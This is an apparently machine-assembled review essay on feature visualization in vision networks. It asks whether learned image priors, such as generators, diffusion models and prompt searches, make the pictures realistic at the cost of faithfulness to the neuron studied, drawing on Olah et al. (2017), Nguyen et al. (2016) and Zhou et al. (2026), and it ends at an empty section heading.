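# Realism and faithfulness in feature visualization with learned image priors

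## What the 2017 article claimed about learned priors

Feature visualization is a method for studying artificial neural networks by making pictures. A network that recognizes objects in photographs consists of layers of small computing elements called neurons, or units. For a given image, each neuron outputs a number called its activation. To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher can search a collection of photographs for those with the highest activation, known as dataset examples. In feature visualization, a computer instead builds a new image that increases the activation. The target can be a single neuron, a channel (one feature detector repeated at every position in the image), or some combination of neurons.

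In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) surveyed methods for producing such images and the problems with each. In one sentence, they wrote that using a model that has learned what real photographs look like gives the most realistic images, but that it may then be unclear what in an image comes from the network under study and what comes from the image model. How strong this claim is depends on how the images are produced.

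### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named the usual method activation maximization and stated it as an optimization problem. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron on image x, with the network's weights fixed. The task is to find an x that makes a(x) as large as possible. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can work out for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the activation. Together these directions form the gradient. The procedure starts from random noise and repeats one update many times:

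x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is a small step size. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) that this resembles training a network, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed.

The method worked surprisingly well on the small images used in 2009. Erhan and colleagues used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and photograph patches of 12 by 12. They rescaled the image to the dataset's average magnitude after each step, and ran each search from nine different noise images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, but the searches no longer converged on a single pattern with patches of 20 by 20 pixels.

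On full-size photographs, the bare procedure characteristically produces high-frequency noise, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show a search for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The final image excites the output strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call such a result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". They report that a long enough search brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the noise dominates. They relate the noise to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier give a wrong label. They also trace part of it to operations inside the network that skip or pool pixels and so leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the rest.

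### From no regularization to real photographs

The remedy is a prior, which is anything that favors some images over others regardless of how the neuron responds to them. *Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google Research blog post, gives a simple example. Searching for "banana" from a starting image of noise does not work very well by itself, but it does when the researchers also require the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlation between neighboring pixels.

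A prior is often written as a penalty R(x), so that the search maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's strength. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why a penalty amounts to a prior in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. The image that maximizes this expression is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), in which the factor exp(−λR(x)) weights each image independently of the neuron. Without a penalty, this weight is the same for every image.

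Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the known remedies on a range from no regularization, where noise dominates the images, to dataset examples, which are all real photographs. Three families of remedies fall between these extremes.

Frequency penalization reduces the noise directly, either by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels (total variation) or by blurring the image a little at every step. Both methods also suppress legitimate fine detail such as edges, though an edge-preserving filter reduces this loss slightly.

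Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image by a small random amount before each step. The optimization then no longer favors noise that excites the neuron only at one exact alignment. Even small transformations help a good deal.

The third family replaces such rules of thumb with a learned prior, a model trained on real images. One version uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (the latent code) into an image, and the search changes the code instead of the pixels. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) does this with a deep generator network. In another version, the model supplies the gradient of an image's probability, and the search increases both activation and probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write that with a strong model, "this becomes similar to searching over the dataset", which is why they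 place learned priors next to real photographs on their range.

Each end of the spectrum has a drawback, and the article presents neither as correct. According to the diagram, weak regularization "avoids misleading correlations, but is less connected to real use". The resulting images look like nothing the network meets in practice, so a strong response to them may have little bearing on what the network does with photographs. Strong regularization "gives more realistic examples at risk of misleading correlations".

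### The authors' own recipe

For most of their own pictures Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert stayed near the weak end. Their search does not adjust pixels directly. It describes the image in a Fourier basis, as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, and scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together, so the authors measured that correlation in the training images and removed it. In these coordinates the search ran for 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. Every step applied the same sequence of operations:

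- pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges
- shift it by up to 16 pixels
- scale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, from a list of five
- rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
- shift it again, by up to 8 pixels
- crop the padding away

*Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses this method, which it credits to the 2017 article. It combines gradient ascent with random rotation, scaling and cropping to visualize directions in a network's activations.

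The change of coordinates is a weak prior, but it is still partly learned, because its color correlations come from real photographs. *Feature Visualization* also leaves open what the change does. In theory, it alters only the path of the search, not which images are best. Yet with every other constraint switched off, it still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns, as a regularizer does.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the clearest reason for researchers to accept stranger pictures, while arguing that certain neurons detect curves. Optimized images for these neurons reliably contain curves, and Olah and colleagues wrote that this "establishes a causal link" because the procedure put everything in the image there to make the neuron fire more. This reasoning assumes that nothing else shapes the image. The assumption is roughly true under weak regularization, but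 it fails by design under a generator, because one change to the latent code can alter thousands of pixels together, including pixels that make no difference to the neuron. *Zoom In* gave seven arguments for curve detectors in all, including one based on dataset examples.

### Faithfulness, realism and ease of naming

Faithfulness is the extent to which what a viewer sees in the picture is there because the neuron responds to it, and realism is how easily the picture could pass for a natural image. The dispute over learned priors is about whether making pictures more realistic makes them less faithful. Either property is easily confused with a third, which is how readily a person can name what the picture shows.

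A picture can be easy to name without being realistic. Olah and colleagues show a picture for a neuron that they take to be a dog detector. They acknowledge that its geometry is impossible, but it is still very informative about what the neuron responds to. Zhou and colleagues, who build their own method on a model of natural images, also insist that interpretability is not the same as realism.

Activation is a poor guide to how easy it is to name what a picture shows. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. It reports several runs of the search, each from a different start, for a brain area known to respond to faces. The cleanest face, with a defined eye, nose and mouth, came from a run with less than the highest activation. The paper recommends looking at all the runs to choose a representative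 picture.

Activation is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues call a set of pictures faithful if it excites the feature strongly enough, on average or in every case. Activation is easy to compute, and a picture that barely excites the neuron has clearly failed. But activation is measured for the whole picture, so it doesn't show which parts contribute. A lifelike street scene may excite a neuron strongly because of one wheel, while the houses and sky contribute nothing. By the stricter definition, much of that scene is unfaithful, whereas the bell-pepper noise is faithful because the network responds to it, even though it is useless to a viewer.

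### The argument in premises

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert never set out their reasoning step by step. The following reconstruction is based on the diagram, the sentence on learned priors and an earlier passage on dataset examples.

1. A strong learned prior confines the search to realistic images.
2. Realistic images carry content that merely accompanies what the neuron detects.
3. The viewer sees only the finished picture and cannot tell from it which content came from the neuron and which from the prior.
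4. So realism comes at the risk of misreading the neuron.

The article's best-supported claim is that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with a row of neurons, each shown with dataset examples beside an optimized image, and captions that ask "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?" Someone who saw only the photographs would have concluded that the first neuron responds to baseballs. Nguyen and colleagues make the same complaint about photographs of a bird on a branch, where the viewer cannot know whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch.

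However, all of this evidence comes from real photographs. It applies to learned priors only to the extent that a learned prior behaves like a search through photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to stripes, and a generator can draw stitching only on a complete baseball. The search will then return a baseball, and the viewer will make the same mistake as with the dataset. If the generator can also draw stripes on their own, the search can return only those, and the viewer need not make that mistake. The article does not examine how tightly any actual generator restricts the search.

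The claim that a viewer can't separate the prior's contribution from the network's is hard to dispute for a single finished picture. But a researcher can change the network while keeping the prior fixed, or change the prior while keeping the network fixed, and compare the resulting pictures. The difficulty is therefore a reason to run these tests, since we can't predict their results from the argument alone.

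Erhan and colleagues raised an earlier form of this worry in their report. One of their networks, a deep belief network, could generate images as well as analyze them, so they fixed one unit in the "on" state and drew samples. The samples looked like training examples, such as whole digits. Activation maximization on the same units produced what looked more like parts of images. They suggested that these parts "may be a more accurate representation" of the unit, since many other units also influenced each sample. They had no objective measure for deciding which was more accurate, and judged the two techniques complementary. The extra content in their samples came from the network under study, whereas a separate image model adds content from outside it.

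### How modest the claim is

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote only that, with a learned prior, it "may be unclear" which parts of a picture the network is responsible for and which parts the prior supplied. This is a tentative claim about what a viewer can know. A picture could be perfectly faithful to the model even if the viewer can't be sure that it is.

The article reports no experiment on this point. It shows how the image develops over the steps of the search under several settings of frequency penalties and random transformations, but it makes no such comparison for learned priors. It also never shows the same neuron visualized both with a generator and with the article's own method. Its main finding is instead that "remarkably simple methods can produce high-quality visualizations".

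*Feature Visualization* also supports some uses of generative models. For showing the variety of things that excite a neuron, it says that "the generative model approach works very well", though the approach can be a bit tricky. It also recommends strong generative priors when maximizing the probability of a class, such as "dog", because they can stop the search from making the other classes unlikely instead of making the image more dog-like, as it often does.

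The article's claim is weaker than "learned priors hide what the neuron responds to". It is also weaker than "learned priors add things the neuron does not respond to", which is closer to the phrase "misleading correlations" but drops the word "risk". A prior adds content when it fills in a background that the neuron does not respond to, and hides content when the neuron responds to something that the prior cannot produce or rarely produces. Zhou and colleagues concede that their own method may hide content by missing "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". Nguyen and colleagues repeat the 2017 worry almost unchanged, then add that, to their surprise, their own tests suggested the opposite. If someone can remove content from the picture without lowering the activation, that would be evidence of adding. Evidence of hiding would be an image that strongly activates the neuron but that the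 search with the learned prior never finds.

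## How a learned generator shapes the picture

How much content a learned prior adds or hides depends on how the search uses the image model. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator to produce every picture. Later methods extend that idea or replace the generator with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps until a realistic picture remains.

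### Training the generator

The generator comes from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016). It reverses part of CaffeNet, the classifier in the bell-pepper example. The sixth of CaffeNet's eight layers, fc6, reduces a photograph to 4,096 numbers, and the generator is trained to reconstruct the photograph from them.

Let x be a photograph, E(x) its fc6 code and G the generator. Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

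- The pixel loss, ‖G(E(x)) − x‖², compares the redrawn picture with the photograph pixel by pixel.
- The feature loss, ‖C(G(E(x))) − C(x)‖², compares the activations that the two pictures produce in an earlier layer of CaffeNet, pool5. C stands for CaffeNet up to that layer.
- The adversarial loss, −log D(G(E(x))), depends on a second network, the discriminator D, which learns at the same time to tell redrawn pictures from photographs. D outputs the probability that a picture is real, so this loss falls as the redrawn pictures become harder to detect.

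The pixel loss alone gives blurry pictures. The code does not record exactly where every detail belongs, so averaging over the likely positions gives the lowest error. In an example from Dosovitskiy and Brox, the target is a pattern of black and white stripes. A plain gray image has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width, even though the shifted stripes look right. The feature loss alone leaves high-frequency artifacts, because many unnatural images produce the same features as a given photograph. The adversarial loss selects the realistic ones. The pixel loss also helps by stabilizing adversarial training, which is otherwise unstable.

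The adversarial loss also trains the generator to invent details that the code doesn't specify. Blurring them would make the picture distinguishable from a photograph, so the generator learns to draw something a photograph might plausibly contain.

CaffeNet supplies both the codes and the feature loss for training the generator. By default, Nguyen and colleagues then used the generator to study CaffeNet itself, and they got their best pictures that way. The prior is therefore not fully separate from the network under study, which makes it harder to tell which parts of a picture came from each.

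### Searching for a code

After training, the generator and the network under study both stay fixed. The search changes only the code y, and looks for the one that maximizes

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

where a is the activation of the chosen neuron. At each step the generator draws a picture from the current code, and the network under study computes the neuron's activation on it. The gradient then runs back through that network to the pixels, and on through the generator to the code. The code moves slightly in the direction that raises the objective.

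The search also clips each of the 4,096 values to between 0 and 3σ, where σ is a standard deviation that Nguyen and colleagues measured on the codes of real photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 never outputs a negative number. They call this clipping a primitive prior on codes, and it substantially improved the pictures.

Some of the realism came from the researchers' choices. They tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking pictures. They chose the layer in the same way, settling on fc6. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers typically gave repeated fragments, whereas codes from its fully connected layers gave much more coherent objects. The network under study was always CaffeNet, so whether a picture shows one whole object or repeated fragments depends at least partly on the generator.

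The search can find only images that the generator can produce. A picture of 227 by 227 pixels in three colors has 154,587 values, and here all of them depend on the 4,096 values of the code. This excludes almost every possible image, including almost all noise. The range of images the generator can produce does not simply match the categories in its training data. A generator trained only on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects, could also produce ballrooms and jail cells when the network under study classified scenes. But it produced poor human and animal faces, even for hidden neurons that seemed to respond to faces. A poor picture of such a neuron may therefore reflect the generator's limits more than what the neuron responds to.

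The generator also ties parts of the picture together. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix of how much each pixel changes with each code value. Leaving the penalty and clipping aside, a small step of size ε in the code changes the picture by approximately

ε · J Jᵀ g

A search over pixels changes each pixel in proportion to its effect on the neuron, so a pixel with no effect stays the same. With a generator, such a pixel can still change because the code links it to pixels that do affect the neuron. Suppose raising one code value makes a lawn mower clearer and the ground beneath it greener. If the neuron responds only to the mower, the search will raise this value, and the ground will turn greener too.

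### The three terms of Plug and Play

As Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) showed in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, which they posted that December, one update rule covers most of these methods. Let p(x) be the probability of image x under a model of natural images, and p(c|x) the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given class c is proportional to p(x) · p(c|x). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the search can follow two gradients side by side:

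x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image toward a generic real image of any class. The ε₂ term moves it toward higher confidence in class c, or toward higher activation if the target is a hidden neuron. The last term adds random noise of standard deviation ε₃ so the search explores different images.

Setting ε₁ to zero removes the pull toward real images, which is equivalent to using a flat prior that favors no image over another. In pixel space, this brings back the noise of unregularized activation maximization.

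Setting ε₁ to zero has much less effect in code space. Nguyen and colleagues reran the deep generator network method without its penalty of 0.005 on the code, and the pictures were qualitatively the same. The generator still produces every picture, so it still acts as a prior, and the penalty adds only a little to it.

Their new version adds a learned prior on the codes. The ε₁ term comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The difference between the autoencoder's output and its input points toward more probable codes. The best pictures came with ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. The classifier's term (ε₂) was therefore weighted 100,000 times as heavily as the realism term (ε₁), and the generator still kept the pictures realistic. A large ε₁ pulled them toward generic images and away from the class.

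The main gain was variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the earlier method repeatedly produced close-ups of a single plant against a green background, while the new one produced a much wider range of views. For a hidden neuron that earlier work had labeled a face detector, the new method produced human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. This variety helps with the 2017 problem, because a viewer who sees only close-ups against green cannot tell whether the green matters.

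A generator does not guarantee a realistic image. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce a given sentence, some of the high-scoring images were unrecognizable.

### Guided diffusion

Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to a diffusion model. They aim for a whole distribution of pictures instead of a single best one:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

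Here p is the image prior, s(x) is the activation and β is the guidance strength. At β = 0, q is the prior. As β grows, images with higher activation become more probable. The gradient of log q is ∂log p(x)/∂x + β · ∂s(x)/∂x, which combines the first two terms of the Plug and Play rule, where β corresponds to ε₂/ε₁. If s(x) is log p(c|x) and β is 1, q is the distribution of images given class c.

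The formula gives the distribution q that is closest to p in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level. That level determines β. So q changes the natural distribution of images only as much as the activation requires. This keeps the pictures realistic, but it also keeps scenery that doesn't affect the neuron, as often as that scenery appears under the prior alongside whatever does excite the neuron.

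To generate a picture, the method runs the diffusion model from noise as usual, but adds guidance at every step. The model estimates the clean image, and the method computes s on this estimate and shifts the noisy image along the gradient of s, in proportion to β. The result only approximates a sample from q, because exact sampling would require computing how the guidance changes the distribution at every noise level, which is generally impossible.

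Zhou and colleagues apply the method mainly to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a network's activations that a second network identifies. These features often have a clearer meaning than single neurons. The method works with any differentiable score, so it can also be used for neurons.

### Searching over prompts

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches for a text prompt instead. A text-to-image diffusion model receives its prompt as a series of vectors, and the method adjusts some of them to raise the neuron's average activation on the resulting pictures. It uses fresh starting noise at every step so the prompt does not become fitted to one noise image. The adjusted vectors need not correspond to any word. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires actual words. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, and an image model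 draws the sentence. The search adjusts an extra input to the language model until the pictures activate the neuron.

Pennisi and colleagues object that the 2016 method limits the search to what its generator learned from its training images, which makes new biases hard to discover. They argue that working through text gives finer control. That may be true, but their search is equally limited to what their diffusion model can generate.

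Prompts also limit which details the search can control. In guided diffusion, the activation's gradient acts on the image itself, so it can alter a texture or curve that has no name. In a prompt search, it acts only on the prompt, and the image model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. If the search settles on the words "lawn mower", the image model draws as much grass as it usually does for those words.

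Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, pictures from prompts can never be closer to the prior than q is at the same average activation. Their divergence from the prior exceeds q's by at least the divergence between q and the nearest distribution that a prompt can produce. The proof does not establish how large that gap is. It may be small for a class such as "lawn mower", which a few words describe well, and is likely to be larger for features inside the network that are hard to put into words.

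### A constructed example: grass under the lawn mower

A photograph of a lawn mower on grass, like the bird on its branch, leaves it unclear which parts of the image a neuron responds to. But Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that if a picture generated for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, "we can be more confident" that the neuron has learned to respond to grass.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of mower images under the prior contain grass, so the odds of grass are 9 to 1. Suppose also that grass adds a fixed amount d to the activation of any mower image. Sampling from q then multiplies the odds of grass by exp(βd).

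If the neuron ignores grass, d is 0 and the odds stay at 9, so grass appears in 90% of the mower pictures however large β is. If d is 0.5 and β is 2, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.72 to 24.5, and grass appears in 96% of the pictures. The table compares this prior with a flat one, which draws mowers with and without grass equally often.

| Effect of grass on the activation (β = 2) | Pictures with grass, strong prior | Pictures with grass, flat prior |
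|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| Adds 0.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 77% | 27% |

The strong prior makes two different neurons look almost alike. Even if a neuron responds less when there is grass, about three in four of its pictures contain grass. Someone who is undecided between the first two rows and then sees one picture with grass should be 52% confident that the neuron responds to grass under the strong prior, and 59% confident under the flat prior. Nguyen and colleagues are right that the grass is evidence, but it is very weak with a prior like this one.

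Looking at several pictures does not help much. Four pictures would all show grass 66% of the time for the neuron that does not respond to it, and 85% of the time for the neuron that does. Stronger guidance does not solve the problem either. At β = 10, grass appears in 99.9% of pictures for the neuron that responds to it, but still in 90% for the other neuron. Very strong guidance can also hide part of what a feature responds to. For example, the pictures that Zhou and colleagues made for one feature shifted from tennis courts to tennis balls as the activation rose.

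One way to tell the neurons apart is to compare the rate in the guided pictures with the prior's own rate. The prior's rate has to come from mower pictures made without the neuron's help, because few of the prior's images overall would contain a mower. By usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 150 guided pictures to distinguish 96% from a known rate of 90%. The 2016 generator has no natural procedure for drawing random samples, so the prior's rate is unclear for that generator.

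Another way to settle this question is to change the prior and keep the neuron. With a prior also trained on mowers in garages and showrooms, the share of pictures with grass might fall to 50% for one neuron and 73% for the other. The new prior must still be able to generate mowers, so the diffusion model trained only on faces, which Zhou and colleagues tried as an alternative prior, would not work here.

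The most direct check is to remove the grass from a picture and measure the activation again. If it drops by 0.5, the neuron responds to grass, whatever prior produced the picture, although the size of the drop depends somewhat on what replaces the grass. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar check in their 2019 survey. They used the deep generator network method to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still included a bird, as the generated pictures had suggested it would.

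## Tests of whether the picture shows the neuron or the prior

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues defended learned priors in 2016, before the objection to them appeared. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, they tested whether their pictures showed "what the neurons prefer or what the prior prefers" by changing the network while keeping the same generator.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

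Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each to sort photographs into 2,000 classes: the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. For the first network, they cut each photograph in the altered classes into quarters and joined the quarters in random order. For the second, they rotated the color channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

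They then ran their usual search on the output neurons, using the generator trained on normal photographs. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail, while neurons for the ordinary classes in the same networks often gave coherent, sharp pictures in realistic colors. A generator that imposed whole objects, natural colors and sharp textures on everything would have drawn normal pictures for the altered classes too. They concluded that the prior "is not so strong that it always generates beautiful images".

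The generator still produced blurred objects for neurons trained on blurred photographs, even though the adversarial loss had penalized it for blur throughout its training. This counts against the first premise of the 2017 argument, that a strong learned prior confines the search to realistic images.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the generator was at fault when pictures looked wrong for no obvious reason, such as patches of fur instead of a dog, or a school bus off to one side. They took five classes with this problem, moved the canonical photographs, which show the object in a standard pose, into five new classes, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The neurons for the new classes gave whole buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The neurons for the leftover photographs gave odd pictures much like the earlier ones.

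The oddness seems to come from what the neurons learned. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs were canonical, compared with 31% for table lamps, which had come out well. The percentages don't explain everything, though, since cups came out badly at 18% and joysticks came out well at 19%.

More direct evidence about backgrounds comes from pictures that Nguyen and colleagues made from snapshots of a CaffeNet during its training. Early on, the pictures for the "swimming trunks" neuron seemed to show people against a blue ocean. By around 300,000 training steps, they showed the garment itself. The generator stayed the same, so the change must have come from the network, and the generator could evidently leave out the ocean. But this is a single neuron, and the evidence is an impression from a video.

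### What these controls leave open

The researchers judged all these results by eye. The altered-photograph and canonical tests covered only output neurons and varied coarse properties that affect the whole image. The networks also shared the architecture of CaffeNet, the network whose codes the generator had learned to turn back into photographs, so the tests used the type of network on which the method works best.

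The design of the classes matters more, because an altered cardoon differs from an ordinary one only in the alteration, so the network had to learn the alteration to tell them apart. Raising the activation therefore pushed the search strongly toward cut-up or miscolored pictures. The same is true of the canonical experiment. Neither experiment shows what the generator does with properties that the neuron ignores, which is where any content added by the generator would appear.

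Testing for added content would require the opposite setup. For example, researchers could train a network on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds, so that grass doesn't help identify them, and then check whether the generator still draws grass. None of the 2016 controls did this.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues answered the 2017 worry by citing the same three altered networks. The result is good evidence that the prior need not hide what a neuron responds to, but much weaker evidence that the prior adds nothing to the picture.

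The survey also suggests using the result to find programming errors. If an error swapped the color channels before images reached a classifier, the accuracy figures might not reveal it, but the generated pictures would have the wrong colors.

### What the generator failed to draw

Other results from the same group show that the prior can hide content. Nguyen and colleagues compared their pictures for hidden neurons with those from an older method, which used a smoothness penalty and started each search from an average of real photographs. The two methods often agreed about what a neuron detects. The exception was faces, which the older method had shown for neurons in several layers but the generator produced poorly.

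The generator in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* had a similar gap. When the researchers searched for images to match captions, it rendered "people" and "giraffe" poorly. Neither is a category in its training set, but that alone cannot explain the failure.

Picture quality also fell when the network under study was less like CaffeNet. Pictures were worse for the classifier GoogLeNet, and worse still for ResNet, whose architecture differs more from CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that depth could also be a cause, because the gradient may weaken on its way through a deeper network. In either case, a clearer picture from CaffeNet than from ResNet would not show that CaffeNet's neuron had learned the clearer concept. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues called this an obstacle to comparing networks, because a prior may be biased toward one of them.

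### Does a recognizable picture explain more?

Nguyen and colleagues reported no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its picture was. An anonymous reviewer of *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* for the NIPS machine learning conference asked why, in that case, more recognizable pictures should improve our understanding of the neuron. Activation maximization is useful because it finds what drives a neuron most, and older pictures that nobody could interpret might activate the neuron even more, since they were made under fewer constraints. The reviewer noted that Nguyen and colleagues had not answered this question.

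The reviewer gave the example of a grasshopper's hearing neuron, which responds most strongly to sounds unlike anything in the insect's natural environment. Another reviewer called the new pictures more natural but doubted that they revealed more than the dataset images that activate a neuron most. For intermediate layers, this reviewer found the old and new pictures "equally uninterpretable". Both reviewers still thought well of the paper.

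Because a picture's clarity does not correlate with the strength of the response, a clear picture is not evidence of a strong response, though it may still be faithful. The grasshopper is also an awkward example to use in support of weak regularization, because it illustrates the 2017 article's own reservation about pictures unlike anything the network normally receives.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, made a comparison that helps to show what a stronger prior does. For the "cardoon" output neuron, they set out four groups of images:

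- the nine training photographs that activate the neuron most
- pictures from the earlier generator method
- random training photographs of cardoons
- pictures from the new method, with its additional learned prior on the codes

The earlier method's pictures resembled the top nine photographs in both type and variety. The new method's pictures were closer to the random photographs.

This is an improvement for generating images, but less clearly one for studying the neuron. The earlier method's closeness to the top nine fits the 2017 remark that a strong model makes the method similar to searching the dataset. However, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of memorization in the first paper when they looked for the training photographs closest to their pictures, both in pixels and in the codes of all eight CaffeNet layers.

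Variety helps a viewer judge the background, but pictures that resemble random cardoons reveal less about what excites the neuron most. They show what cardoons look like in ImageNet, which anyone can learn from the labeled photographs. The extra variety is more valuable for a hidden neuron, because it has no labeled class.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their pictures on Inception, a classifier they had not used to make them. It assigned 59.6% of the pictures to the intended class, compared with 76.1% for real photographs. The pictures therefore contain many features typical of their classes, but we can't tell from the score which of these features the original network used.

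### Equal activation and clearer pictures

Zhou and colleagues came closer to answering the reviewer by comparing methods at similar activation levels. They randomly chose 100 high-activation sparse autoencoder features from DINOv3, a large vision model, and tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the top four dataset images did.

They compared their guided diffusion method with MACO, a form of activation maximization that changes the image directly, without a learned generator, and with Diffexplainer, the prompt search by Pennisi and colleagues. They measured picture quality with two automatic metrics, QualiCLIP and NRQM, for which higher scores are better. Human raters then saw four pictures at a time, without the method's name, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a concept.

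| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| Diffexplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| Guided diffusion | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

So a learned prior can make pictures clearer with almost no loss of activation. Two AI raters, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also preferred guided diffusion.

The size of the advantage is less certain. There were only four human raters, and their individual scores in the appendix give slightly different averages, 2.88 for guided diffusion and 2.02 for MACO. One rater scored the two almost equally, at 2.90 and 2.77, while another gave 3.57 and 1.02. Without the second rater, the gap between the averages shrinks from 0.86 to 0.30. The QualiCLIP advantage over MACO also disappeared in a later layer of the model, although the NRQM advantage remained.

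Other results show that the feature does influence the pictures. Zhou and colleagues drew 2,000 images from the diffusion model without guidance, and one feature's mean activation on them was about 0.001. With guidance, it reached 16.17. The prior alone almost never produces what this feature responds to.

Clarity also depends on the target. GPT-5.4 gave pictures made with the same diffusion method an average rating of 2.24 for 100 random neurons and 2.90 for the 100 sparse autoencoder features. If the prior alone made pictures clear, the two averages should have been similar.

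DEXTER, which searches for a prompt made of actual words, can produce plausible pictures that have little to do with the feature. For a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, its best picture reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues show this failure for one feature, but report that DEXTER often failed to maintain the activation. This kind of error is easy to catch by measuring the activation.

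### Equal activation and different content

Content added by the prior is harder to detect. Matching activation does not show which parts of a picture the feature responds to, and the ratings show only that people can see a shared concept. The raters' descriptions agreed slightly more for guided diffusion than for the other methods, but raters can agree on the wrong concept. In the 2017 example, people might agree that the neuron detects baseballs when it may respond only to stripes.

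Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the problem themselves, in an experiment about something else. They wanted to show the danger of adding a second goal to the search. Alongside the feature's activation, they rewarded images that matched a text prompt describing a great white shark, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The distribution they aimed for satisfies

log q(x) = log p(x) + β s(x) + η f(x) + constant

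where f is the match with the prompt, η is its weight, and the other symbols are as in guided diffusion. Across four example pictures, the match with the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed drastically. The activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

They conclude that a second goal can take over the picture while the activation stays the same. The prior enters this sum in the same way as the prompt, and both favor some images over others for reasons unrelated to the feature. If a prompt can add a shark without changing the activation much, a prior can add a lawn or a sky. The natural-image prior is a much more sensible influence than an arbitrary prompt about sharks, so its additions are more plausible and therefore harder to notice.

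Diffexplainer is a less artificial example. Its pictures reached roughly the required activation, but for many features they suggested different concepts from the dataset images, MACO and guided diffusion. Zhou and colleagues reasonably take the agreement among the other three as a sign that Diffexplainer had drifted, which they could not have inferred from the activation.

They also kept the features fixed and changed the prior, replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures, and that readers should interpret any explanation relative to the prior used to produce it.

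The paper reports only image quality for this test. Even the faces-only prior scored higher than MACO on both measures, though probably few of the 100 features concern faces. The scores evidently measure how good a picture looks, not whether it fits the feature. It would have been more useful to record which content appeared under both priors and which under only one.

Zhou and colleagues concede that even a broader prior might hide unnatural patterns. The 2016 generator could at least draw cut-up and miscolored objects. Zhou's group did not run a similar test with altered training images, so it remains unclear how far a diffusion prior would allow such pictures.

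### The same problem in brain decoding

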